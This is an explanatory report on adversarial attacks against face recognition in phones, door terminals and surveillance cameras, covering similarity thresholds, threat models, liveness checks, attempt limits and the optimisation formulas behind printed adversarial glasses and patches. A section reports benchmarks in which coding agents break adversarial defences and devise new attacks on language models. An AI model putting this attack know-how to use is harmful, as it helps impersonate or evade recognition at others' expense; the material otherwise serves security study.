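# Adversarial attacks on phone cameras and face recognition: what works outside the laboratory

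## How face recognition on phones and security cameras reaches a decision

Face recognition software automatically compares a picture of a face with one or more stored faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it in place of a passcode, shops and banks use it to approve payments, and police forces and building owners run it on camera footage. In an adversarial attack, someone tries to make the comparison give the wrong result by using a pattern that a computer has calculated to cause the error. Whether the attack works on a product in daily use depends on every step from lens to decision, and the neural network that most research studies is only one of those steps.

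The Straits Times' *Paying with your face in an age of deepfakes* (2026) lists supermarket tills, phone locks, office and home doors and immigration control as places where face recognition can now replace a card or key. The consequences of a false match differ between them. At a door, it lets in an intruder. On a phone, it exposes messages, photographs and saved logins. An iPhone also uses the same match to approve Apple Pay purchases, according to Apple's *Biometric security*, so an error can cost the owner money. To open an account by selfie, a customer typically scans an identity card and takes a live picture, and software compares the two faces; if it wrongly accepts them as a match, a fraudster gets an account in someone else's name.

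When a system searches a camera feed for a wanted face, a false match may send officers after a bystander, and a miss lets the wanted person pass undetected. On a phone, a miss is only a nuisance, because the owner can enter the passcode instead.

### From a scene to 512 numbers

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a paper that argues for abolishing face recognition, describes how a typical current system processes an image from a security camera. The frame holds about 2 million pixel values. A face detector finds the face and marks five landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. In a step called alignment, the system then rotates and scales the face so that the landmarks sit at fixed positions in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. A neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The system compares this list with a stored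 one to get a similarity score, and bases its decision on that score.

The crop size and the length of the list come from work such as *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which set out a training method that many later systems adopted. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, still uses the 112-pixel crop, the five landmarks and an ArcFace network with 512 outputs.

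The early steps, detection and alignment, can substantially affect a system's accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an older recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. *CipherFace* (2025), a design for encrypted face matching, cites research that credits detection with up to 42% of overall performance and alignment with another 6%. Anything an attacker wears or holds in front of the lens has to pass through both steps before it can influence the embedding. If it stops the detector from finding a face, the system computes no score, so the attacker can hide from a street camera this way but can't unlock a phone.

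Face ID, Apple's system for iPhones and iPads, follows the same steps but uses more data. According to Apple, the phone first checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. The front camera then projects thousands of infrared dots to measure the shape of the face, and also takes an infrared picture. A protected part of the processor turns these data into what Apple calls a "mathematical representation", in effect an embedding, and compares it with those stored at enrolment. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, after a successful match, or a near miss that the owner immediately follows with the passcode, the phone may keep the new representation for a limited number of further matches, so the stored data that an impostor has to match change gradually.

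A liveness check is separate from face matching and tests whether a living person is in front of the camera (later sections cover the sensors involved). A face can match well and still fail this check. Apple trains a separate neural network for it, to resist photos and masks. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes attack detection as an addition to the comparison pipeline. Many academic attacks target only the matching network, so on a phone that has both tests, they must still get past the liveness check.

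### Similarity and the match threshold

The network learns to produce its numbers from labelled photographs. Deng and colleagues gave each person in the training set a central direction in a 512-dimensional space and scaled every embedding to the same length, so that only the angle between two embeddings mattered. To make training harder than the task required, they added 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between each photograph and the centre for the person shown before computing the error. A photograph 40 degrees off centre was therefore treated as 69 degrees off, and the network could reduce its error only by packing pictures of the same person tightly together and keeping different people apart. After training, they discarded the list of training identities and kept the part of the network that computes embeddings, which also works on people who were never in the training data.

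To compare two embeddings x and y, most such systems compute their cosine similarity. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for camera surveillance, gives it in the usual form:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, treated as vectors. S is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it can be as low as −1.

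In a simplified example, the stored embedding has three numbers, (2, 1, 2), and a length of 3. Three people step up to the camera, and each of their embeddings also has length 3. *City Sentinel* treats a score above 0.35 as a match, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* requires a score above 0.72.

| New embedding | x · y | Score S | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 | match | match |
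| (2, −2, 1) | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | match | no match |
| (2, 1, −2) | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 | no match | no match |

One system accepts the person in the middle row as the stored person and the other rejects them, although both use ArcFace networks and the same formula. Expressed as angles, the lower threshold accepts any face within about 70 degrees of the stored one, and the higher threshold accepts any face within about 44. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold using 200 test pairs, on which it had a precision of 0.93 (the share of declared matches that were right) and a recall of 0.81 (the share of true matches the system found). *City Sentinel* also set its threshold by experiment.

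Raw scores from different products are even harder to compare. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) warns that each algorithm has its own scale for scores. In Grother's slides, two recent algorithms compared pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart and returned 6803.72 and 0.4118, both strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562 for the same pictures and failed to match them. How far an attack raised "the similarity score" therefore means little unless the paper also gives the threshold and the error rates at that threshold.

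There are two such rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall short of it. (NIST calls these the false match rate and the false non-match rate.) Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second, and Grother describes the choice as a policy decision for the system's owner. NIST's ongoing test of one-to-one matching uses a default false acceptance rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at that setting, even an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 wrongly rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs.

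### One stored face or a gallery of thousands

Unlocking a phone is verification (1:1). The user claims to be the owner, and the phone compares the new face with the owner's stored data. Looking for a wanted person in a crowd is identification (1:N), where the system compares one face with a gallery of N people. According to *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), verification checks one pair's similarity score against a threshold, while identification ranks the whole gallery by similarity.

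The size of the gallery changes what an error rate means. If p is the false acceptance rate for one comparison and the search consists of N independent comparisons, the chance that a person who is not in the gallery triggers at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p as long as that product is small. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this model and a caveat with it: a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons, and some hold their false alarms steady as the gallery grows. Where the model does apply, a rate of one in a million produces a false match in about 1% of searches against 10,000 people and in about 63% of searches against a million. Grother's own demonstrations search for his face among 12 million others. At the same setting, nearly every search of a gallery that large for an absent person would turn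 up somebody.

An automatic face recognition system ("lights out", in Grother's phrase) needs a threshold strict enough that it can act on a match without human review. An investigator can instead review a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, with no threshold. In Grother's illustration, the three highest scores are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top face, but an investigator who reviews eight candidates sees all three. A person can evade the automatic search by pushing the score of their match below 3.0, but to evade the investigator they have to rank below eight other people, and the investigator still looks at the pictures of the candidates who remain.

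### Attacks by aim and by point of entry

In impersonation, an attacker tries to be accepted as a particular other person, so the similarity to that person's stored embedding must reach the threshold. In dodging, the attacker tries not to be recognised, so the similarity to their own stored embedding must stay below it. Grother describes the two as maximising and minimising the score, and Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". A low threshold such as 0.35 makes impersonation easier and dodging harder, and a high one does the reverse, so an owner cannot protect against both by moving the threshold.

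Impersonation leaves less room for error than dodging. An impersonator has to bring the 512-dimensional vector for their face close to one specific direction, while a dodger can move it in any direction that takes it far enough from their own stored vector. A success rate for dodging is therefore no evidence that impersonation would work under the same conditions, and only impersonation can defeat a phone lock.

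An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered by optimisation so that a model gives a wrong answer. The term describes how the input is made, not how it reaches the model. In a **presentation attack**, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a mask or a patterned accessory, to interfere with recognition. In an **injection attack**, the attacker replaces the image stream between the sensor and the face detector with other data, so no face needs to be in front of the camera.

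A **physical attack** is an adversarial example in the form of an object, a screen image or light that the camera itself records. It is therefore also a presentation attack, but one that uses a pattern computed by optimisation, for example on a pair of glasses. An ordinary photograph of the phone's owner is a presentation attack but not an adversarial example, because nobody computed a pattern for it.

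These distinctions affect how to interpret much of the research. Kilany and Mahfouz describe adversarial attacks on face verification mostly as invisible noise that the attacker adds to the image submitted for checking. In a laboratory, this requires only access to the image file. On a phone, the camera takes the picture, so even an attacker with a perfect file still has to inject it. A 99% success rate on image files therefore applies only to an attacker who can already bypass the camera. It doesn't show how well the same pattern would work if it first had to pass through air, optics, detection and alignment.

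Attackers can also target the stored face. Some passport offices accept photographs that applicants supply, and Grother warns that these could be morphs, single images that blend two people's faces so that both can later match the document. Phones are less exposed because they enrol faces through their own cameras and Apple requires a passcode to change the enrolment.

### What a one-in-a-million figure measures

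Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. This is a false acceptance rate, the probability that a face drawn at random from the population scores above the threshold. It does not measure the odds that an attack succeeds, because an attacker can search among anything that can be put in front of the camera for an input that scores above the threshold, and needs only one.

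NIST's tests compare photographs with photographs, and the middling algorithm above accepts about 99% of genuine pairs. If a door lock used that algorithm with an ordinary colour camera and no liveness check, a good photograph of an authorised person would presumably open it nearly every time, without any optimisation. The false acceptance rate would still be one in a million, because it is measured by comparing images of different people. A more accurate algorithm would make the lock slightly easier to fool, since it would recognise the photograph more reliably.

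Even when nobody is attacking the system, a false match rate holds only for the population on which it was measured. Apple says that false matches are more likely for twins and siblings who look like the user, and for children under 13. Grother's slides include an algorithm with a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000 (about 1 in 33,000). Its measured rate was about 1 in 1,550, more than twenty times as high, among men aged 20 to 35 for some pairings by country of birth. An impostor who can choose whose phone to try, or who to send, therefore has a better chance of a match than the stated rate suggests.

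Poor images also raise the false match rate. In another of Grother's examples, a face picture of only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score against a different person, although nobody had optimised it to do so. The picture was outside the range of images the algorithm was built for, and Grother advises operators to keep anomalous inputs out of these networks. Adversarial examples are outside that range by design, which is a reason to expect that error rates from ordinary photographs will predict little about them.

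Mohan (2018), writing for Google's Android team in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, noted that neither false acceptance nor false rejection accounts for an active attacker, and described two further measures. The spoof acceptance rate is how often a sensor accepts a genuine recording of the owner, such as a picture of their face. The impostor acceptance rate is how often someone succeeds by mimicking the owner. Both are much closer to what a thief would try. However, a computed pattern that looks like nobody in particular fits neither definition well, so a phone can score well on both measures without having been tested against one.

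The false acceptance rate is still useful for studying attacks only because it sets the threshold, which determines how far a pattern has to move the score. An attack that raises the similarity between two strangers from 0.1 to 0.5 would succeed in a system with a threshold of 0.35 but fail in one with a threshold of 0.72.

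## Who the attacker is and what each target allows

A phone thief and a fraudster trying to open a bank account in a stranger's name both need a false match, but they work under very different conditions. The thief has the phone but gets only a few tries before it asks for the passcode. The fraudster can practise at home for weeks and apply to several banks. A threat model describes these conditions: what the attacker wants, what they know about the target model, which part of the input they control, how many attempts they get, how much time and money they need to prepare, and whether anyone is watching. A success rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

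### Goals, knowledge and control

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), provides standard terms for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, and in a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data. Impersonation and dodging are both integrity violations.

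The taxonomy also lists six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the test data, which is the input to the finished model. Some attackers can also choose the labels on training samples, and some have query access, which lets them submit inputs and see the results. A person standing in front of a locked phone controls only the test data and has limited query access, seeing only whether the phone unlocks. NIST calls these evasion attacks and describes the physical ones as "physically realizable". One of its earliest examples is a pair of printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition.

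A white-box attacker, in NIST's definition, knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. NIST considers this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Gray-box attackers are in between and may know the architecture but not the parameters. Kilany and Mahfouz say white-box access is rare because a model's designers usually keep its parameters to themselves. But the two camera designs in the previous section both use ArcFace networks, and anyone can download trained networks of that type. If the maker of a door terminal has installed one unchanged, an attacker may already have a copy of the network that makes the decision, and lack only the threshold and the stored faces.

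NIST AI 100-2 covers adversarial examples but leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. A fraudster who replaces the camera feed may combine an adversarial example with a software break-in, and AI 100-2 does not cover the break-in.

Attackers also differ in how strange their input may look. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted them by this freedom in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). The most restricted attacker is given an image and may change it only in ways that no human could detect, while an unconstrained attacker may present anything. The paper classes a thief with a stolen phone as unconstrained. A banned person who has to walk past guards must look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face, but is also unconstrained if there are no guards.

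The table applies the six questions to four attackers. The entries are typical cases, and a particular product may be stricter or laxer.

| | Thief with a stolen phone | Remote fraudster at account opening | Intruder at a door terminal | Person avoiding a watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Impersonate the owner | Impersonate the person on an identity document | Impersonate anyone enrolled | Dodge recognition |
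| **Knowledge of the model** | Black-box; sees only whether the phone unlocks | Black-box; sees acceptance or refusal, perhaps with a reason | Black-box, or more if the product uses a public network | Black-box; sees no result at all |
| **Access to the input** | Anything held before the phone's sensors | Anything held before the camera, possibly also the image stream and the document | Anything carried to the terminal | Own face, clothing and accessories |
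| **Attempts** | A handful, then the passcode | Set by the provider, but there are other providers | Often limited only by time at the door | One walk past, recorded in many frames |
| **Preparation** | Two days at most on an iPhone, unless planned before the theft | Weeks if necessary, with costs spread over many applications | Days or weeks, with visits to the site | Days or weeks; has to work at every camera on the route |
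| **Person watching** | Nobody | Possibly a reviewer | Passers-by, sometimes a guard | Guards, police and the public |

Even the impersonators' goals in the top row differ in difficulty. The thief has to match one particular face, the owner's. At a door that identifies people by searching a gallery, the intruder can choose whichever enrolled employee is easiest to imitate. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar choice among attackers, in which a group of banned people needs to get only one member in and can send the one with the best disguise.

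Feedback matters to an attacker as much as freedom does. A thief learns immediately when an attempt fails, but a person who walks past a street camera in disguise gets no feedback and may not find out that the disguise failed until an officer arrives.

### Deployability as a chain of probabilities

To impersonate someone, an attack has to survive each stage of the system. Deployability, the chance that it succeeds against a working system, is therefore a product:

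D = P(face detected) × P(liveness passed | detected) × P(match | detected and live) × P(no one intervenes | match)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the trials that got through the stages before it. Suppose the detector finds a face in 70% of trials, half of those pass the liveness check, and 80% of the remainder match the target. If nobody is present to intervene, the last factor is 1 and

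D = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28

A paper that tested only the matching network could report this attack as 80% successful. At a door where a guard would stop half of the successful impostors, D falls to 0.14. Without the guard, a perfect match rate would raise D only from 0.28 to 0.35, while improving the liveness factor from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise it to 0.39, so an attacker should put more work into liveness.

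The conditions in the formula matter because the stages are not independent. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a liveness check, an image-quality test and a face match in sequence. The researchers presented printed photographs of the target under coloured light chosen by a computer search. In the setup that worked best, 96% of the photographs fooled the liveness check and 88% passed all three stages, so the later stages accepted about 92% of the photographs that reached them.

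The researchers also tried one fixed colour for all photographs. With the camera square to the print, 95% passed the liveness check and 87% passed the whole chain, so about 92% of those that passed the liveness check also passed the later stages, as before. With the camera at an angle, 60% passed the liveness check and 42% the whole chain, which lowered that share to 70%. The angle therefore reduced success at both the liveness check and the later stages. Multiplying the best liveness result from one paper by the best matching result from another misses this effect and overestimates D.

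A dodger, by contrast, needs only one stage to fail. If a camera detects the face with probability 0.9, the system then matches it with probability 0.6, and an officer acts on half of the alerts, the person gets caught with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 and gets away 73% of the time. A second such camera on the route would reduce that to 53% if the two fail independently.

### What an attempt limit does

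The formula for false matches in a gallery also applies to repeated tries. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For five tries, this is 30% at p = 0.07 and 67% at p = 0.20. Android uses the same two values of p to grade how well sensors resist fakes, as a later section explains. The attack with a deployability of 0.28 would reach 81% in five tries.

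On Apple's devices, Face ID stops after five failed matches and the device requires the passcode. Recent editions of Google's compatibility rules for Android phones permit up to 20 failed tries, with enforced waiting times, before the phone must require the PIN, pattern or password. A manufacturer may choose a lower limit. With 20 independent tries, the two chances would rise to 77% and 99%.

Apple also limits how long an attacker has. An iPhone requires the passcode after a restart, after the owner locks it remotely, and when nobody has unlocked it for 48 hours. A thief who starts preparing after the theft therefore has at most two days, and probably less, since most owners quickly notice a missing phone.

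A low attempt limit also rules out running many black-box attacks on the target phone, because they refine a pattern step by step by querying the target. Cao and colleagues report that such attacks usually need between ten thousand and a million queries. The thief has to do that work elsewhere, against a surrogate model or a second phone, and arrive with a finished object.

The percentages above are too high for an attacker who repeats the same trick. Suppose one in five pairs of patterned glasses works on a given phone every time and the rest never do. The average success rate across many pairs is 20%. A thief with one pair still has only a 20% chance after five tries, because each further try repeats the first result. If instead half of the pairs work 40% of the time and the other half never do, the average is again 20%, but five tries with one pair give a 46% chance of success, compared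 with 67% if the tries were independent.

Repeated tries with a real object are also only partly independent. The thief can change the angle, distance and light between tries, but the pattern, the hidden model and the owner's stored face stay the same, and these may decide most of the outcome. For a given average rate, the formula is therefore an upper limit on what a thief gains by trying one object repeatedly. Tries with several different objects would be closer to independent, but the objects would cost more to make and could still fail together if the attacker had computed them all on the same surrogate model.

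*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of adversarial examples. Published rates can be the same whether an experiment used a hundred photographs of one pair of adversarial glasses or one photograph each of a hundred pairs, but only the second experiment shows how likely a newly made pair is to work.

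Each camera a disguised person passes gives the operator of a watchlist another chance to recognise them. If a disguise has a 7% chance of failing at each camera, independently of the others, the wearer has about a 30% chance of being recognised at least once after passing five cameras.

### Would a real attacker compute a pattern?

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter to criminals. Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton examined papers that proposed defences against adversarial examples. In well over fifty of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change its pixels only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, but found no compelling case. A phone thief, for example, does not need to hide a pattern from anyone.

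This criticism applies to invisible noise on image files, but much less to patterned glasses or a patch, which nobody claims are undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues list the stolen phone among the scenarios worth studying. As evidence that such attacks can work, they cite a press report about hackers who said they had beaten Face ID. However, they define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, so the report does not show that a computed pattern can beat Face ID.

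Their second objection is harder to rebut for physical attacks. They asked whether an attacker would choose this method over one that needs no knowledge of machine learning. In their best-known example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. Computed stickers take effort and may not work on the car's vision model, whereas knocking the sign over works on every model. For an attacker who has to pass a checkpoint as an authorised person, they expected a high-quality prosthetic disguise to be the better choice, because it would also fool the guard.

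Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), who include staff of Meta and the Norton Research Group, reached a similar view from industry experience in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient tells an attacker how small changes to the input would change the model's output, and most white-box attacks depend on it. The paper cites abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics instead. It covers, among other material, 100 phishing web pages that evaded detection and a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to build threat models around the attacker's costs.

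Three years later, there was apparently still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this point. This is a good reason to doubt that real attackers use gradients against face recognition, but it is indirect. A thief with five tries would gain more from careful computation in advance than a phisher, who can send thousands of variants and see which ones get through.

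The title of the 2023 paper does not rule out attackers who optimise, since they can do so without gradients, by making random changes and keeping the ones that help. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers this kind of adversary in its discussion of the same objection. In face recognition, Cao and colleagues needed no gradients to search for their coloured light. The search adjusted only three numbers and used only the liveness check's decision to accept or reject the picture.

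### Published attacks as cheap tools

The counterargument is that the person who uses an attack need not be the one who computed it. This is routine in ordinary software security. Metasploit, a widely used toolkit, comes with exploits for many known flaws, and its users do not have to understand how anyone found the flaws. A physical attack could spread in the same way if one design worked on many phones and many faces. Wang and colleagues call such designs universal, and note that they are hard to optimise and succeed less often than a pattern made for one face.

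Cao and colleagues found some support for this concern in a survey of 40 people who said they worked in industry. After seeing examples of different attacks, 78% considered the visible kinds more harmful in practice than nearly invisible noise, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All of them named cheap equipment as a factor in how threatening an attack is. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The survey is weak evidence, since the researchers recruited anonymous participants through a crowd-work website and included their own attack among the examples, which participants rated the most threatening. The customer reports may also concern ordinary photographs and masks.

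The same paper shows that a cheap tool can do far worse against a commercial product than in the laboratory. The researchers took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours and submitted them to two companies' liveness checks, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%, against 96% in the laboratory. These results may somewhat understate the attack, because limited access prevented the researchers from optimising the colours for the two models. A criminal who had downloaded somebody else's method would be in a similar position. If the tries were independent, an attacker making five would have a 43% chance of passing the first check at least once and a 15% chance of passing the second, and the picture would still have to pass the face match. Even the lower rate may be worthwhile for an attacker who can apply at many companies or target many people.

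*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a comparable gap for image classifiers that companies run as cloud services. Papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective on the real services.

Few researchers have tested attacks on face recognition against complete systems such as phones and payment apps. In their survey of 40 papers, Wang and colleagues cite 26 papers for experiments in controlled laboratories and four for tests on complete systems. In the laboratory studies, researchers typically photographed people wearing a printed adversarial object and passed the pictures to an open model or a commercial matching service. That procedure tests detection and matching but usually leaves out the phone's sensors, its liveness check and its limit on attempts.

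### Whether AI agents lower the skill needed

Until recently, an attacker who wanted to adapt a published method had to read and repair research code and work out why an optimisation had stalled. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, may now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 published defences of image classifiers. An agent received a defence's code and had to produce slightly altered images that the defended model misclassified.

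The researchers divided the defences into 24 that experts had rewritten as clean exercises and 51 in their original research code. A combination of their best agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the originals. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025, broke 79% and 30% by itself. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the originals. Newer models had improved mostly on the messy original code, which is the kind an attacker would find online.

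An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, shows where the agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues split the task into steps and counted how many of the 51 original defences the best agent of the time carried through each one. It got 31 running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A simple one-step attack worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. The agent lost the most defences, 20, while trying to get other people's code to run. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

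These success rates are probably out of date. In *ExploitGym (2026)*, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120, each within a two-hour limit. Standard defences made the agents succeed substantially less often but did not stop them entirely. In *Claudini (2026)*, agents devised new white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Neither paper covers cameras or face recognition, but their results suggest that adapting published attack code takes less human skill than it did in early 2025.

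In all three benchmarks, the agents had advantages that a phone thief lacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent had the defence's source code and 1,000 image files, could change the pixels directly, and could test its work without limit. An agent can perhaps give an unskilled attacker a good pattern for a surrogate model, but it cannot predict how the hidden model in a particular phone will respond, and someone still has to hold a printed object in front of a camera for each test.

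The saving in skill and time therefore helps some attackers in the table more than others. A fraudster at account opening who already controls the image stream could benefit most directly, because this attacker works with files, as the agents did. Faster computation helps the thief mainly because the thief has only 48 hours, which is little time to learn the subject but may be enough to run a tool.

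## How a physical attack is computed, and defences aimed at the pattern

The attack code that an agent might adapt is an optimisation program. It starts with a picture, measures how a face recognition model scores it, and changes the picture step by step until the score crosses the match threshold. If the attack uses an image file, the program can change any pixel. A physical attack uses the same calculation with extra terms, because the pattern must still work after it has been printed and photographed.

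### Changing a score pixel by pixel

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values, three for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The gradient shows how changing each value affects the similarity score, and the program moves every value in the direction that helps the attacker.

Tiny changes are enough because there are many of them. Suppose each value affects the score by only 0.00001 per level. Moving every value two levels in the direction that raises the score adds about 0.75, as long as the effects add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.004.

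In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried this on a model that recognised 2,622 celebrities. They had white-box access and let the program alter the whole face. For 20 randomly chosen people, both dodging and impersonation succeeded in every attempt, with an average change of only 1.7 levels per pixel.

They did not expect this result to hold outside the computer. Printing and scanning such patterns introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than 13 times the change that had fooled the model. If an attack depends on one pixel being two levels brighter than its neighbour, printing and scanning will usually erase the difference.

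### Printed pictures and a phone camera

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how much of an attack survives being printed and photographed. They used pictures of everyday things and a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so their results are not about faces. They printed clean and altered pictures, photographed the sheets with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran the classifier on the cropped photographs. They did nothing to prepare the patterns for the camera.

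Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, takes a single step:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

X is the picture, y is its correct label and J is the classifier's error. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so almost every pixel value changes by the full amount ε. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps, each changing pixel values by one level, and recomputes the gradient after each step while keeping the total change within ε. A third method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability.

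To compare the methods, the researchers defined a destruction rate:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)]

C is 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 if it does not, and T stands for printing and photographing. The denominator is the number of attacks that worked on the image file, meaning that the classifier labelled the clean picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly. The numerator is the number of those attacks that stopped working in the photograph. If 50 attacks work on files and the classifier labels 20 of those pictures correctly after photography, d is 40%.

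| Method | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Least likely label | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen pictures, and only some of them count towards d (roughly 50 for the fast method at ε = 16), so differences of a few points mean little, but the methods differ by much more than that. At ε = 16, the least-likely method cut the classifier's accuracy on image files to 1.0%, the basic iterative method to 28.4% and the fast method to 36.3%. On the photographs the order was reversed, with accuracies of 60.0%, 49.0% and 36.4% respectively.

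Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer patterns that iterative methods produce. Many small corrections can find a combination of pixel values that fools the classifier almost perfectly, but its success depends on those values being exact. One large step produces a cruder pattern that depends less on exact values. A second experiment supports this explanation, because high confidence before printing was a bad sign for an iterative attack. When the researchers chose only pictures whose altered versions fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence before printing, the destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method.

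In simulations of camera effects, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the adversarial examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

The destruction rate understates how hard impersonation is. It counts an attack as surviving if the classifier still gives any wrong label, even one the attacker did not choose, so it corresponds to dodging.

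### The terms of a physical attack objective

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey with the same title as Kurakin's paper, divide the losses between two stages. Manufacturing turns the computed pattern into an object and loses colours and fine detail. Re-sampling turns the object back into an image and adds the effects of light, angle, distance and the camera. An attacker can't remove either stage but can include both in the optimisation. A typical objective is to find the pattern p that minimises

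E_t [ L_id(t(x′)) ] + λ₁ · TV(p) + λ₂ · NPS(p), where x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

The mask M confines the change to an accessory. It equals 1 for the pixels that the glasses, hat or sticker will cover and 0 everywhere else, so x′ is the attacker's photograph x with the pattern pasted in. The glasses used by Sharif and colleagues covered about 6.5% of the picture, or some 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels. But the program could change these pixels by any amount, because the glasses only had to look like glasses. Larger changes are more likely to survive a printing error of 23 levels.

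The position of the patch matters as well as its size. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested a patch on the forehead. Trimming the top had little effect, but removing the edge near the eyebrows made the attack almost completely ineffective.

The identity loss, L_id, measures how far the attack is from its goal. If the system compares embeddings, L_id can be 1 − S for impersonation, where S is the similarity to the target, and for dodging it can be the similarity to the attacker's own stored face. The models in the glasses study instead assigned each face a name from a fixed list, so the loss fell as the target's probability rose or, for dodging, as the wearer's own probability fell.

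E_t stands for expectation over transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of attacks on face recognition, the program simulates rotation, scaling, cropping and changes in light and viewpoint, and minimises the average loss over all of them. Suppose pattern A scores 0.90 from the front but 0.20 when the head turns left or right, while pattern B scores 0.60 from the front and 0.55 when the head turns either way. An attack computed on a single frontal photograph would select A. An attack averaged over the three views would select B, which averages 0.57 to A's 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, B also succeeds in every view.

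Averaging can still favour a pattern that fails in one of the three views. A pattern that scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 would average 0.67 and beat B. The method also prepares a pattern only for the transformations the attacker thought to simulate. The next section covers how much real changes of light, angle and distance reduce success.

TV, or total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels:

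TV(p) = Σ √[ (p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))² ]

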